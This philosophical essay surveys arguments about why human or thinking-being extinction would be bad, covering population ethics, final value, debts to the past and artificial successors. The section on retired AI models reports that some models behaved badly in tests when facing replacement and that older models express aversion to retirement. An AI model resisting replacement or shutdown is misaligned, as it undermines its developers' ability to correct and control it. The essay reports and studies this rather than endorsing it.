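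Mogensen also raises an objection based on Frick's own principle. Over the last 500 years, humans have caused mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians to die out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions. If other species also have final value, someone who wants to protect what is valuable has to count these losses against our survival. Frick could say that thinking kinds matter far more than others, but he would have to add that claim to his argument.

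### Responsibility, and debts to the dead

The philosopher Hans Jonas offered a different reason for keeping thinking beings in existence. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that our first duty is to ensure that beings capable of taking responsibility, such as humans, continue to exist. We do not owe this duty to future people, so it would not lapse if there were none, whereas an obligation to make them happy would. He concluded that nobody may gamble with humankind's existence and that humanity has no right to commit suicide. On his view, the ten people in CHILDLESS do wrong even though they harm nobody.

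Jonas's main premise supports the all-minds reading more directly than the kind reading, because any being capable of responsibility would satisfy it. A critic could raise an objection like Clifton's against it. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make extra promises so that we can keep them. Responsibility may be similar, in which case no responsibility goes unmet once nobody is left. Jonas would have to reply that the existence of beings who can answer for what they do is good in itself. That is another claim about final value, and anyone who doubts Frick's first premise will probably doubt this one too.

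Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue without appealing to final value that even a unanimous decision to let humanity die out would wrong the people of the past who made sacrifices for posterity. In their main example, Jeff needs a new liver through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his, although this will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most of us feel that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting what he gave up. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone makes a great sacrifice she was not obliged to make, reasonably judging that it will let another person achieve a greater good, that person wrongs her by failing to pursue that good. Our ancestors fought wars and endured hardship partly for later generations. If we let humanity end, we make their sacrifices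 less worthwhile.

An Epicurean would say that nobody can wrong the dead, but anyone who accepts Nagel's view of the secretly betrayed man can resist this.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, describe her example of someone who gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, only for them to spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns says the neighbours betray no trust because they never agreed to anything, and that we never agreed to anything with our ancestors either. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust but may be justified, since giving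 up the kitchen might be too much to ask. They add that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there need not be an exact point at which its benefits have been realised.

Finneron-Burns also asks who would benefit if humanity survived. One candidate is humanity itself, which would have a longer life. But if length were all that mattered, one human who lived for two billion years would do more for humanity than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years. The other candidates are future people, who would benefit by existing. She thinks this begs the question against readers who deny that anyone can benefit that way. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a good life can be good *for* someone without being *better* for her than never existing. They point out that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who helped avert a nuclear war during a false alarm, although many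 of us would never have been born if the war had happened. On their account, we would be creating future people for the sake of the dead rather than for those people's own sake.

The reply to the charge of question-begging seems fair, but the debt is modest. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that a past sacrifice cannot oblige anyone to make a greater one, and that such debts should be broadly in line with our own long-term interests. If the last generation strongly preferred not to have children, their ancestors' hopes probably could not require them to. The argument also would not protect a new kind of thinking being for which nobody had yet made a sacrifice.

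### Fanciullo's continuum

On each of these accounts except perhaps Jonas's, humanity's survival has a value beyond the welfare of future people, but that value depends on those people having decent lives. Fanciullo calls such theories *additional value views*. He prefers the *welfare aggregation view*, on which the value of humanity's future is the total welfare of the lives in it. He objects that additional value views provide no way to determine how much the additional value is worth.

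He starts by comparing extinction with three possible futures. To keep early deaths out of the comparison, he allows extinction to be gradual, with a last generation who live out their lives and die by about 2200. The futures go on indefinitely, and nobody in them can ever improve matters.

- **Everyone is miserable.** Extinction is clearly better. To deny this, one would have to think humanity so valuable that it outweighs almost any amount of suffering.
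- **Every life is barely not worth living.** Fanciullo presumes that defenders of additional value will prefer extinction here too. Frick, for instance, says that our reason to sustain humanity would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living.
- **Every life is barely worth living.** Survival is better than extinction, because the lives are good and humanity continues.

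We can move between the last two futures through a series of others, starting with every life slightly good and making one life at a time slightly bad. Fanciullo asks at what point in the series survival stops being better than extinction.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth +1 or −1, and that extinction counts as 0. Replacing a good life with a bad one lowers the total by 2. The third column of the table adds 100 for humanity's survival in every case. The last column adds 100 only if total welfare is not negative.

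| Bad lives out of 1,000 | Welfare alone | Welfare plus 100 | Welfare plus 100, on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1,000 | +1,100 | +1,100 |
| 500 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 501 | −2 | +98 | −2 |
| 550 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 | −1,000 |

Fanciullo's dilemma concerns the row with 501 bad lives, where total welfare is just below zero. If a defender of additional value says that survival is not better than extinction there, then the additional value can't outweigh −2, so it is worth at most 2, the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. That is very little for something that defenders call the final value of humanity. It would change whether survival is better than extinction only where total welfare was exactly neutral, so the theory would hardly differ from the welfare aggregation view.

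The defender may instead say that survival *is* better with 501 bad lives. Then it must stop being better at some higher number. In the table that number is 550, but only because the additional value was set at 100, and there was no reason to choose 100 over 40 or 300. Fanciullo thinks any choice would be arbitrary.

One reply is that a slightly bad future in which humanity survives may be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Derek Parfit called this relation *imprecise equality*. To illustrate it, he asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems to have been, but they were not exactly equal either, since one more good paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Fanciullo admits that this reply is coherent and may be plausible. But a future in which all 1,000 lives are bad is supposed to be definitely worse than extinction, so there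 must still be a point at which "imprecisely equal" gives way to "worse". The only principled point he can find is the last step, where the last good life disappears. He rejects this because one slightly good life among so many could hardly make such a difference.

The argument doesn't depend on his guess about the second future. Someone who thinks humanity should survive even if every life is slightly bad presumably thinks it should not survive if lives are worse than some level, and the same series can extend down to that level.

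At the end of the paper, Fanciullo considers the reply that there may be a correct weight that we don't know. He agrees, and says he has not shown additional value views to be false. He claims only that our inability to work out what they imply should make us suspicious of them, especially since the welfare aggregation view always gives a clear answer.

It gives a clear answer partly because the example states each life's welfare in advance. To decide whether a real life is barely worth living, we would have to weigh years of friendship against years of pain, and there is no principled way to say exactly how much of one makes up for the other. Arbitrary-looking boundaries arise almost wherever we weigh different goods against each other. Frick deliberately takes no stand on how weighty our reasons to preserve humanity are. That leaves his theory incomplete, but it is not evidence that humanity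 lacks final value.

The first half of the dilemma also fails if the additional value is conditional. In the last column of the table, survival is worse than extinction whenever total welfare is negative, just as it is when only welfare counts. The additional value in that column is 100, not 2, and it could be a million. It would rarely decide whether survival is better than extinction, but it could make survival much better, and so affect how much we should give up to secure it. Frick's phrase "outweighed or cancelled" allows this reading, since a value that bad lives cancel is different from one that they outweigh.

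In 2024 Fanciullo said in a note that conditional theories faced major worries. Fanciullo (2025), in *Human extinction and conditional value*, is more favourable to them. He distinguishes *outright value views*, on which humanity's survival has its additional value unconditionally, from *conditional value views*, on which it has that value only if some further condition holds. He concludes that the recent attacks are a problem for outright value views, and that many conditional value views avoid them entirely but face a further challenge.

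The table shows a problem with the simplest conditional theory. When the 501st life changes from slightly good to slightly bad, the value of the whole future falls by 102, only 2 of which is lost welfare. It is hard to believe that one person's slightly worse life could cancel the value of an entire kind. Letting the additional value shrink gradually as more lives go badly would remove the sudden drop, but someone would then have to say how quickly it shrinks.

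## Which minds would have to survive

Anyone who wants to secure humanity's survival needs to know what would count as survival. On the simplest definition, humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Bostrom prefers to define humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we should value. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use "human" for our own species and for any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* for a more demanding definition, on which humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

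Her test cases show how far apart these definitions are:

- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population.
- **The Stupid Virus.** An infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People live on, but without complex language, art or science.
- **Hell on Earth.** Every human life is wretched, for example because of a worldwide tyranny.
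- **Uploaded minds.** People transfer their minds to computers, and no biological humans remain. The uploads keep their memories, values and consciousness, and they continue to make discoveries.

If we take the definitions literally, and assume that no other intelligent life from Earth is around, they give these results:

| Case | Species | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
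| Last Man Standing | survives | survives | survives | ends |
| The Stupid Virus | survives | ends | survives | ends |
| Hell on Earth | survives | survives | survives | ends |
| Uploaded minds | ends | survives | survives, if their moral status is comparable | ends |

The Stupid Virus is the most relevant case for a claim about thinking beings, because a kind of thinking being disappears although nobody dies. Those who catch the virus suffer a loss like the one Nagel's brain-injured man suffers. Their descendants never have the capacity to reason, so they don't lose it. Yet most people would think the disaster continued long after the first generation, which suggests they want thinking to survive, not just the species. Greaves and MacAskill's wording doesn't capture this, since it includes *Homo sapiens* by name, whatever condition the species is in.

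Finneron-Burns's verdict on Hell on Earth is harder to accept. Suppose the tyranny falls after a century and people flourish again. On her definition, humanity ended and then came back, even though the same families lived through the whole period. In discussing Frick, she distinguishes between flourishing as part of what humanity is and flourishing as what makes humanity valuable. The second view seems better here, since it lets us say that humanity survived the tyranny in a terrible state. Similarly, in Last Man Standing, it would be odd to tell a couple reading to their children that humanity is extinct, even if almost everything it might have achieved is lost. Bostrom's notion of existential catastrophe covers both cases without calling either extinction, and he explicitly includes a small population that "ekes out a miserable existence".

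The uploads also raise the question of whether the survivors have to be human. Frick argued that we can respect humanity's value without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns replies that this is true of the Great Sphinx, which lasts if we leave it alone, but that humanity is more like a forest. Its trees die, so it survives only if new ones grow. But a forest can change from oak to beech over centuries and still be the same forest. Whether humanity could survive a similar change depends on what we valued in it.

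### Shiller's case for artificial successors

The idea that artificial minds could be desirable replacements for us is not new. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a 2024 commentary, traces it to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. The most direct argument for it comes from Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. In outline:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
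2. We will be able to leave out many of our faults, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so these minds could have much better lives than ours.
3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial minds could make better use of them.
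5. So, once we can create such minds, we should let our species die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and argues for the third. Most of us think it would be wrong to heat the planet for our own profit, even if the people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise. If a change in who exists does not excuse making the future worse, Shiller sees no good basis for thinking it removes our reason to make the future better. This step does not assume that adding happy beings improves the world. Someone who thinks creating a happy being is neutral may still think that, if somebody will exist anyway, it is better that they be happy.

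Shiller rules out killing, coercion and mass suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, accompanied by artificial children. He does not want to bar anyone from having human children. He says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species.

One objection is that struggle and limitation give human lives much of their worth. Shiller grants that some obstacles may be good for us, but argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. He adds that if some imperfections are valuable, designers can include them. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. He answers that it will probably be easier to build good minds from scratch than to repair ours, and that human bodies will still need a lot of food and space. His answer is a prediction about technology,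 and the case for replacement would be weaker if it is wrong.

Shiller also considers the objection that humans should survive because they add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that we could still keep a token number of humans in small communities. This concession matters more than he suggests, because *Homo sapiens* would then not go extinct, and a defender of the kind reading might accept nearly everything else in his proposal.

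The weakest point in Shiller's argument is the claim that replacement would require little sacrifice from us. Many people would regard the end of humankind as a very great loss, even if they lived out their own lives in comfort. Shiller treats this attachment as a bias that we should try to set aside, like favouring our own race or sex. If it is a legitimate concern, his principle may not apply, because it requires only comparatively small sacrifices.

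### Williams and the human point of view

Williams (2006) defends this attachment in *The Human Prejudice*. He agrees that we aren't important to the universe, because it has no point of view from which anything could be important. But humans can still be more important *to us*, and in his view our special concern for them expresses only that.

Critics call this concern "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the two differ in structure. When racists had to defend their practices, they invented false claims about their victims' intelligence or character. The reason "it's a human being" needs no such support. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how well they reason. Williams also notes that women and oppressed peoples could speak for themselves and demand justifications, whereas humans will always have to act as trustees for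 other animals.

That last difference would disappear if we met other thinking beings, and Williams ends with such a case. Benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive, study our history, and conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until we are gone. People who have given up all partiality towards humans might have to agree, since they could not rule out that their reluctance was a self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

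The example strongly supports resisting aliens who want to remove us, but it is a weaker objection to Shiller, who threatens nobody. Loyalty to humanity may be like loyalty to a family, which is a reason to look after its members. Few people think family loyalty obliges anyone to have children to continue the family line.

Outsiders have no reason to share our loyalty to humanity, just as they have no reason to share someone's attachment to a grandmother's teapot. Williams's argument therefore supports our preference for human successors, but not the claim that the *world* loses something when humanity ends. He would reject the idea of a cosmic loss altogether.

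Finneron-Burns appeals to Williams to explain why human bodies belong in her definition. She accepts that it would not matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or machines had these capacities, but says it may matter to us. She then draws the stronger conclusion that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. Our kinship with other humans doesn't establish this, since a man who would much rather leave his house to his daughter than to a stranger can still think it better to leave it to the stranger than to burn it down.

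### What REPLACEMENT costs

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them. CONTINUE contains 10 × 80 + 90 × 60 = 6,200 units, and REPLACEMENT contains 10 × 40 + 90 × 60 = 5,800. The difference of 400 is what the ten existing people lose by dying early, so on this view the end of humanity adds no further loss.

Small changes in the example can therefore reverse the ranking. If each new mind had a welfare of 65, REPLACEMENT would total 6,250 and be the better outcome despite the killing, though a defender of the total view can still condemn the murders. If instead the ten live out full lives, as Shiller wants, and the 90 new minds follow them at their original welfare, the total is 6,200, the same as in CONTINUE. Any improvement in the new minds' lives would then make replacement better.

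Frick's final-value argument gives humans no automatic advantage either, since the new minds may have the capacities he values in us. But he counts a sense of history among those capacities, and he thinks much of humanity would be lost if generations never overlapped. Much of what he values would survive if the new minds grew up among the ten and learned their languages, jokes and unfinished projects. Most of it would be lost if they began after the ten had died and knew nothing of them, even if the newcomers were biologically human. Someone with Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things would regret the end of humankind in both cases, though presumably less in the first.

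How humanity ends may also affect what we think of its successors. The forum post *unpicking extinction* treats the gradual change of our species into something else as not bad in itself, but its writer has "a hard time thinking of anyone who would murder me as a worthy successor". Murder is a reason to condemn the killers, but a much weaker reason to think that the lives of minds born afterward are worth less.

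### Are we the only ones?

Ord gives a reason for caring about our survival that doesn't rely on loyalty to our species. As Finneron-Burns reports, he points out that we know of no other creatures that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. He fears that if we fail, nothing will be left to push the world towards what is best or just. Ord would extend the word "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we create. His argument, often called the argument from cosmic significance, depends on a factual premise, that there are no other moral agents, and an evaluative one, that it matters greatly that the universe contains some.

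Williams would dismiss talk of cosmic significance as a muddle. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, replies that the cosmic standpoint is just the widest possible view, which takes in everything of value anywhere, and not the perspective of the cosmos itself. We can ask how much attention something deserves on that view even if all value ultimately comes from human attitudes. Disagreements about where value comes from therefore don't settle whether we are significant.

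Kahane also distinguishes a thing's significance, which depends on what else of value exists, from its intrinsic value, which does not. A stain on a suit is just as bad when a tragedy is happening nearby, but it no longer deserves attention. The size of the universe doesn't in itself make us less significant, since empty space contains nothing of value. We may have immense cosmic significance or very little, and Kahane thinks we can't yet tell which.

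If moral agents exist elsewhere, Ord's argument loses most of its force, because moral agency would continue without us. Their existence makes no difference on the total view, because the 90 later people in CONTINUE have 5,400 units of welfare between them, and a universe without those people lacks that welfare however many aliens it contains.

The argument from cosmic significance also has the awkward implication that how bad an extinction is depends on whether any other moral agents remain. Suppose two equally good kinds of moral agents live in different galaxies, and one dies out before the other. If all that matters is that the universe contain some moral agents, the first extinction is no further loss and the second is a catastrophe, although the two kinds were equally valuable. A defender could say that the first extinction matters too, but would need another reason, such as the value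 of the kind itself or the welfare of its members.

Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Losing the Future*, another part of the online supplement to their book, that the expansion of the universe and the speed of light limit a disaster on Earth to a few billion galaxies at most. For the same reasons, aliens who are far enough away could never reach Earth. They could keep moral agency going elsewhere, but they couldn't protect animals or prevent suffering here. If moral agents matter partly because they can do these things, such aliens would make up for only part of our absence.

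### Alien and artificial kinds

The claim that the loss of *any* thinking being is a grave harm covers aliens as well as humans. Bostrom's definition and Greaves and MacAskill's both exclude aliens, who neither originate on Earth nor descend from us. Excluding them is reasonable in a definition of *human* extinction, but it is a poor guide to why the end of a kind of thinking being would be bad. By Frick's reasoning, the extinction of an alien species with our capacities would be just as grave as our own. On Williams's view, each species could give less weight to the other's extinction than to its own.

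The extinction of a kind of artificial mind might be worse than human extinction. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds whose claims to resources and influence would be "superhumanly strong". If their claims are that strong because they have more at stake than we do, their deaths could be greater harms than ours.

Artificial minds also make it harder to say what a kind is. Biological kinds take a very long time to evolve, but a laboratory might one day create a hundred kinds of thinking being in a week. If it then decided not to continue them, and nobody died, it is hard to believe that the loss of each kind would be comparable to the end of humanity. Perhaps a kind acquires most of its value through its history, so a week-old kind has little so far. But the individual reading applies however new a kind is. If these minds are thinking beings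 with lives worth continuing, killing any of them is a grave harm.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that we should avoid creating such minds until we understand what we are doing. He imagines trillions of artificial people who are peaceful and support themselves, but who care intensely about making giant cheesecakes. If they asked for the vote, we would have to choose between ruling over people who matter as much as we do and letting their tastes shape the galaxy. He advises waiting because we can give a machine sentience later, but we can't undo the creation of a person. This makes Shiller's plan look more dangerous, since we can't simply discard our successors and try again if we make a mistake in designing them.

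Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that we could choose the design. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no reason to expect this process to produce minds that want the universe to contain happiness. In *Losing the Future* they guess that efficient thought doesn't require consciousness, much as the chess computer Deep Blue played well without pleasure or pain. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than 50 percent", and the chance that it would care about *happy* consciousness lower still. Nobody currently has the evidence to do much better than guess. If the 90 new minds in REPLACEMENT felt nothing, and if welfare consists only in feelings, the outcome would total 400 units, the same as KILLING.

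They want a future of people who care about one another and live full and varied lives. They say they don't much care whether our descendants, or the beings we create, have two eyes or five in a billion years, so their objection to replacement is not that the successors wouldn't be human. They would also consider it a tragedy if galaxies were filled with tiny brains that each felt maximum pleasure for ever. A total view that counts only pleasure might rank that future above almost any other, so they must think a good future requires more than a large sum of pleasure.

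Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take the opposite approach to successors from Shiller's. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them from extinction. They see artificial successors as a fallback in case we fail. But on their own account of what makes humans valuable, the successors would preserve all of that value only if they were conscious.

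### Keeping retired models

Developers already have to decide what to do with AI models they no longer use. No one knows whether any of these models is sentient, and people also dispute whether they think in the sense that matters here. In November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers set by training, and with them Anthropic can run the model again. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but not to act on those preferences. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond any he had seen at other AI labs.

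Concern for the models themselves was only one of Anthropic's reasons, and the company called it the most speculative. The others were that users grow attached to particular models, that researchers want to study old ones, and that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. The company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, at the model's request, gave it a place to publish essays. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company remains uncertain about the moral status of its models, and doesn't promise every model the same treatment.

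In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects that retirement disrespects the many models, especially older Claude models, that express a strong aversion to it. Newer models express much less aversion, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Because training shapes a model's statements about itself, neither the expressed aversion nor its decline is good evidence of what, if anything, retirement is like for a model. Anthropic also warns that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

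If some future model were a thinking being, its retirement might be closer to a long sleep than to a human death, because the company could run it again from stored weights. This assumes that the restored model would be the same individual. If the claim is instead about kinds of thinking being, a kind with no active members would not be irretrievably lost until the last copy of the weights was deleted.

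## The good lives that extinction would prevent

If humanity dies out, the people who would have come after us will never exist. Those who want to make preventing extinction a global priority appeal to this loss most often. They evaluate future lives in different ways, but Beard and Kaczmarek note in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) that all of them agree the value of those lives vastly outweighs the other bad effects of extinction.

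The idea goes back at least to the Victorian utilitarians. Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He was considering what would follow if everybody refused to have children, so his case is closer to CHILDLESS than to KILLING. He also held that a population should keep growing past the point where average happiness is highest, as long as total happiness still rises.

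### The Argument from Additional Lives

Frick sets out this reasoning in *On the survival of humanity* under the name of the *Argument from Additional Lives*, in order to reject it. He finds early versions in the work of Jonathan Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit. In outline it runs:

1. All else equal, adding a happy life makes the world better.
2. So, all else equal, the more happy lives there ever are, the better.
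3. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be.
4. So, all else equal, it is better if humanity survives for longer.
5. We have moral reason to make the world better.

It follows that, all else equal, we have moral reason to ensure that humanity survives. A "happy life" here is just a life worth living. The fifth premise is modest, since someone's rights or a promise could outweigh the reason it gives us. Frick includes "all else equal" because humanity's survival might add happy lives and still make the world worse overall, for instance by greatly increasing animal suffering.

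Many philosophers reject the first premise because they think that adding a happy life is neutral. John Broome disagrees with them, but he doesn't endorse the argument either, because he is unsure how good a life has to be before adding it improves the world.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the capacity to think. Sidgwick considered it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, and if happy human lives make the world better, happy lives of other sentient beings should too. The argument therefore offers little support for the kind reading. It gives us a reason to regret the absence of good lives, and thinking is relevant only because thinking beings can have such lives.

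The simplest theory behind the first two premises is the total view, which ranks the four outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Welfare of the 10 | Welfare of later lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | 800 | 5,400 | 6,200 |
| REPLACEMENT | 400 | 5,400 | 5,800 |
| CHILDLESS | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| KILLING | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The absence of the 90 later people is a loss of 5,400 units, compared with the 400 that the ten lose by dying early. So the harmless extinction in CHILDLESS comes out 5,000 units worse than REPLACEMENT, and even in KILLING the absence of later people is a greater loss than the deaths.

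### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known statement of this thought comes at the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

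His reason is how long the future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were compressed into a day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could continue this history, so killing them too would prevent the rest of it.

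The same pattern can appear in the ten-person example. Suppose a war kills eight of the ten early and the other two rebuild, so that 90 later people still live as well as they would have in CONTINUE. The total is 8 × 40 + 2 × 80 + 90 × 60 = 5,880, only 320 below CONTINUE. If the war kills all ten, the total is 400. The last two deaths lower the total by another 5,480, about 17 times as much as the first eight, and 5,400 of that is the welfare the 90 later people would have had.

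Parfit says two different groups would agree with him. Utilitarians like Sidgwick would point to the lost happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would say the highest achievements in these areas are still to come. Parfit's favourite example is non-religious ethics, which many people have studied systematically only since about 1960.

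This second route doesn't need the first premise of the Argument from Additional Lives. Someone can think that adding one more contented person is neutral and still regret the discoveries that nobody will make. But the route requires the future to be better than the past in the ways that matter, not merely longer, and Parfit says only that high hopes for this are not irrational.

### How many people?

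In an essay on nuclear war in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan put a number on the people yet to come. He assumed that the population stays at roughly what it was then, that people live for about a century, and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species:

5 billion people × (10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years) = 500 trillion people

By that measure, he wrote, extinction puts a million times more at stake than a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions.

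Bostrom took Parfit's billion years and assumed that the Earth could support at least a billion people throughout. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. Schubert and colleagues report that he considers this estimate conservative and adds that these lives could be much better than the average life today. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the estimate beyond the Earth. If our descendants could reach about 10²⁰ stars, and one in ten had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, those 10¹⁹ planets could each support 10¹⁶ lives, for a total of 10³⁵. If minds can run on computers, Bostrom's figure rises to at least 10⁵⁸.

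The gap between 500 trillion and 10⁵⁸ comes entirely from what each author assumes about space travel, computers and how long humanity will last. All such figures describe "potential, not prophecy", to use a phrase of Ord's that Mogensen quotes, and a forecast would have to multiply them by the chance that this potential is realised. Greaves and MacAskill, who try to estimate an expected number of future lives, use 10²⁴. If humanity faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, it would last another thousand years on average, long enough for about 80 billion lives at today's population.

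Even on this pessimistic assumption, the 80 billion future lives would be ten times the number of people alive now, so on the total view they would make up most of the loss. But the claim that extinction is *incomparably* worse than any smaller disaster depends on the larger numbers, and on the idea that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives.

### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit himself gave the most famous reason to doubt that idea. He imagines a population, A, whose members have excellent lives, and another, B, with twice as many people who are each more than half as well off. B therefore has the larger total. Repeating this step eventually leads to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. On the total view, Z can be the best of these populations. The view thus implies what Parfit calls the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of at least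 ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal.

On the scale of the four outcomes, ten billion people at level 80 have a total welfare of 800 billion. A population of 801 billion people at level 1 would have a higher total. Parfit later described such lives as free of suffering but containing nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

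Parfit thinks a defender of the total view cannot simply reply that nobody will ever face this choice. We lack the resources to create Z, but we can understand what it would be like by imagining a drab life and then a great many of them. He contrasts Z with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gains so much from whatever others give up that everyone ought to be sacrificed to it. Nobody can picture such a being, because it would have to be millions of times better off than the luckiest person we know.

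The repugnant conclusion doesn't show that extinction is no loss. It concerns a trade between how many people live and how well they live, and extinction eliminates both. A person can believe that every extra happy life makes the world better, as the first two premises say, while denying that enough drab lives could make up for the loss of excellent ones. For example, each extra life might add less value than the one before. If the first adds 1 unit, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, every life adds something but the total never reaches 2. The Argument from Additional Lives still holds on this view, but preventing an astronomical number of lives no longer implies an astronomical loss.

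Parfit discusses views of this type that apply the limit separately to each period of history. They appeal to anyone who cares about survival, because the total view also has the odd feature of giving no weight to when people live. Suppose the 90 later people could live either in nine successive generations of ten or all at once, alongside the existing ten, after which humanity would end. If their lives went equally well, both histories would total 6,200, and the total view implies that they are equally good. Most people who fear extinction would not think that a larger final population made up for it.

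Defenders of the total view can reply that crowding makes lives worse, and that the future has much more room than the present. Both points are true and explain why nobody recommends crowding as a substitute for survival. But the total view still implies that nothing would be lost if the same number of people lived equally good lives in a shorter time. Limiting how much value each period can contain avoids this implication, because a new century can then add value that more people in an existing century could not.

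But these views have a problem with suffering. Few people would accept that misery stops mattering once there is enough of it, so the limit applies only to the good. Suppose a century with ten billion happy people and one person whose life is wretched is good on the whole. If very many such populations lived in the same century, on different planets, the value of their happiness would reach its limit while the wretched lives kept adding up. The century could then be terrible, even though every person fared exactly as before and the proportion of wretched lives was unchanged. Parfit finds this absurd and rejects the limit because of it.

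Mogensen describes another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have recently revived. It keeps the total view but measures each life with two numbers, one for something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures" and one for lower pleasures. We add up each number across the population, compare the higher totals, and use the lower totals only to break a tie. A life in A might then be (100, 0) and a life in Z (0, 1), and no number of Z lives could outweigh A. The obvious objection is that the smallest gain in higher goods outweighs any amount of ordinary comfort, although Nebel adjusts the comparison to avoid some objections of this sort. Applied to extinction, the view implies that a future of pleasant but drab lives, however long, would be worth less than one more generation with poetry and friendship.

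### Will the future be good?

Even if more good lives always make the world better, the third premise holds only if the future contains them, and the conclusion is of little use if the bad that comes with them outweighs the good. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether humanity's future would be worth it, given that people will go on suffering and despairing as well as loving and enjoying things. He leaned towards yes, but Mogensen points out that he put it cautiously, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good".

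In a talk, Parfit imagined everyone choosing to live very long lives, after which history ends because there are no future people. Some pessimists would see nothing bad in this, because they think most lives contain too much suffering to inflict on anyone. Parfit found their view fairly plausible for earlier centuries but believed our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering.

The evidence about human lives today is moderately encouraging. Mogensen cites a worldwide survey in which about 84% of people called themselves very or quite happy, though he adds that people may exaggerate. Animals pose a harder problem. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. Some writers think these birds have the worst lives of any farm animal, but two agricultural economists who reviewed the conditions concluded that broiler farms do not cause large-scale suffering.

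Suppose the 90 later people in CONTINUE keep 2,000 farmed animals, each with a lifetime welfare of −3. The animals' welfare adds up to −6,000, which lowers CONTINUE's total to 200. CHILDLESS, with a total of 800, would then be better, even though every human life in CONTINUE is well worth living.

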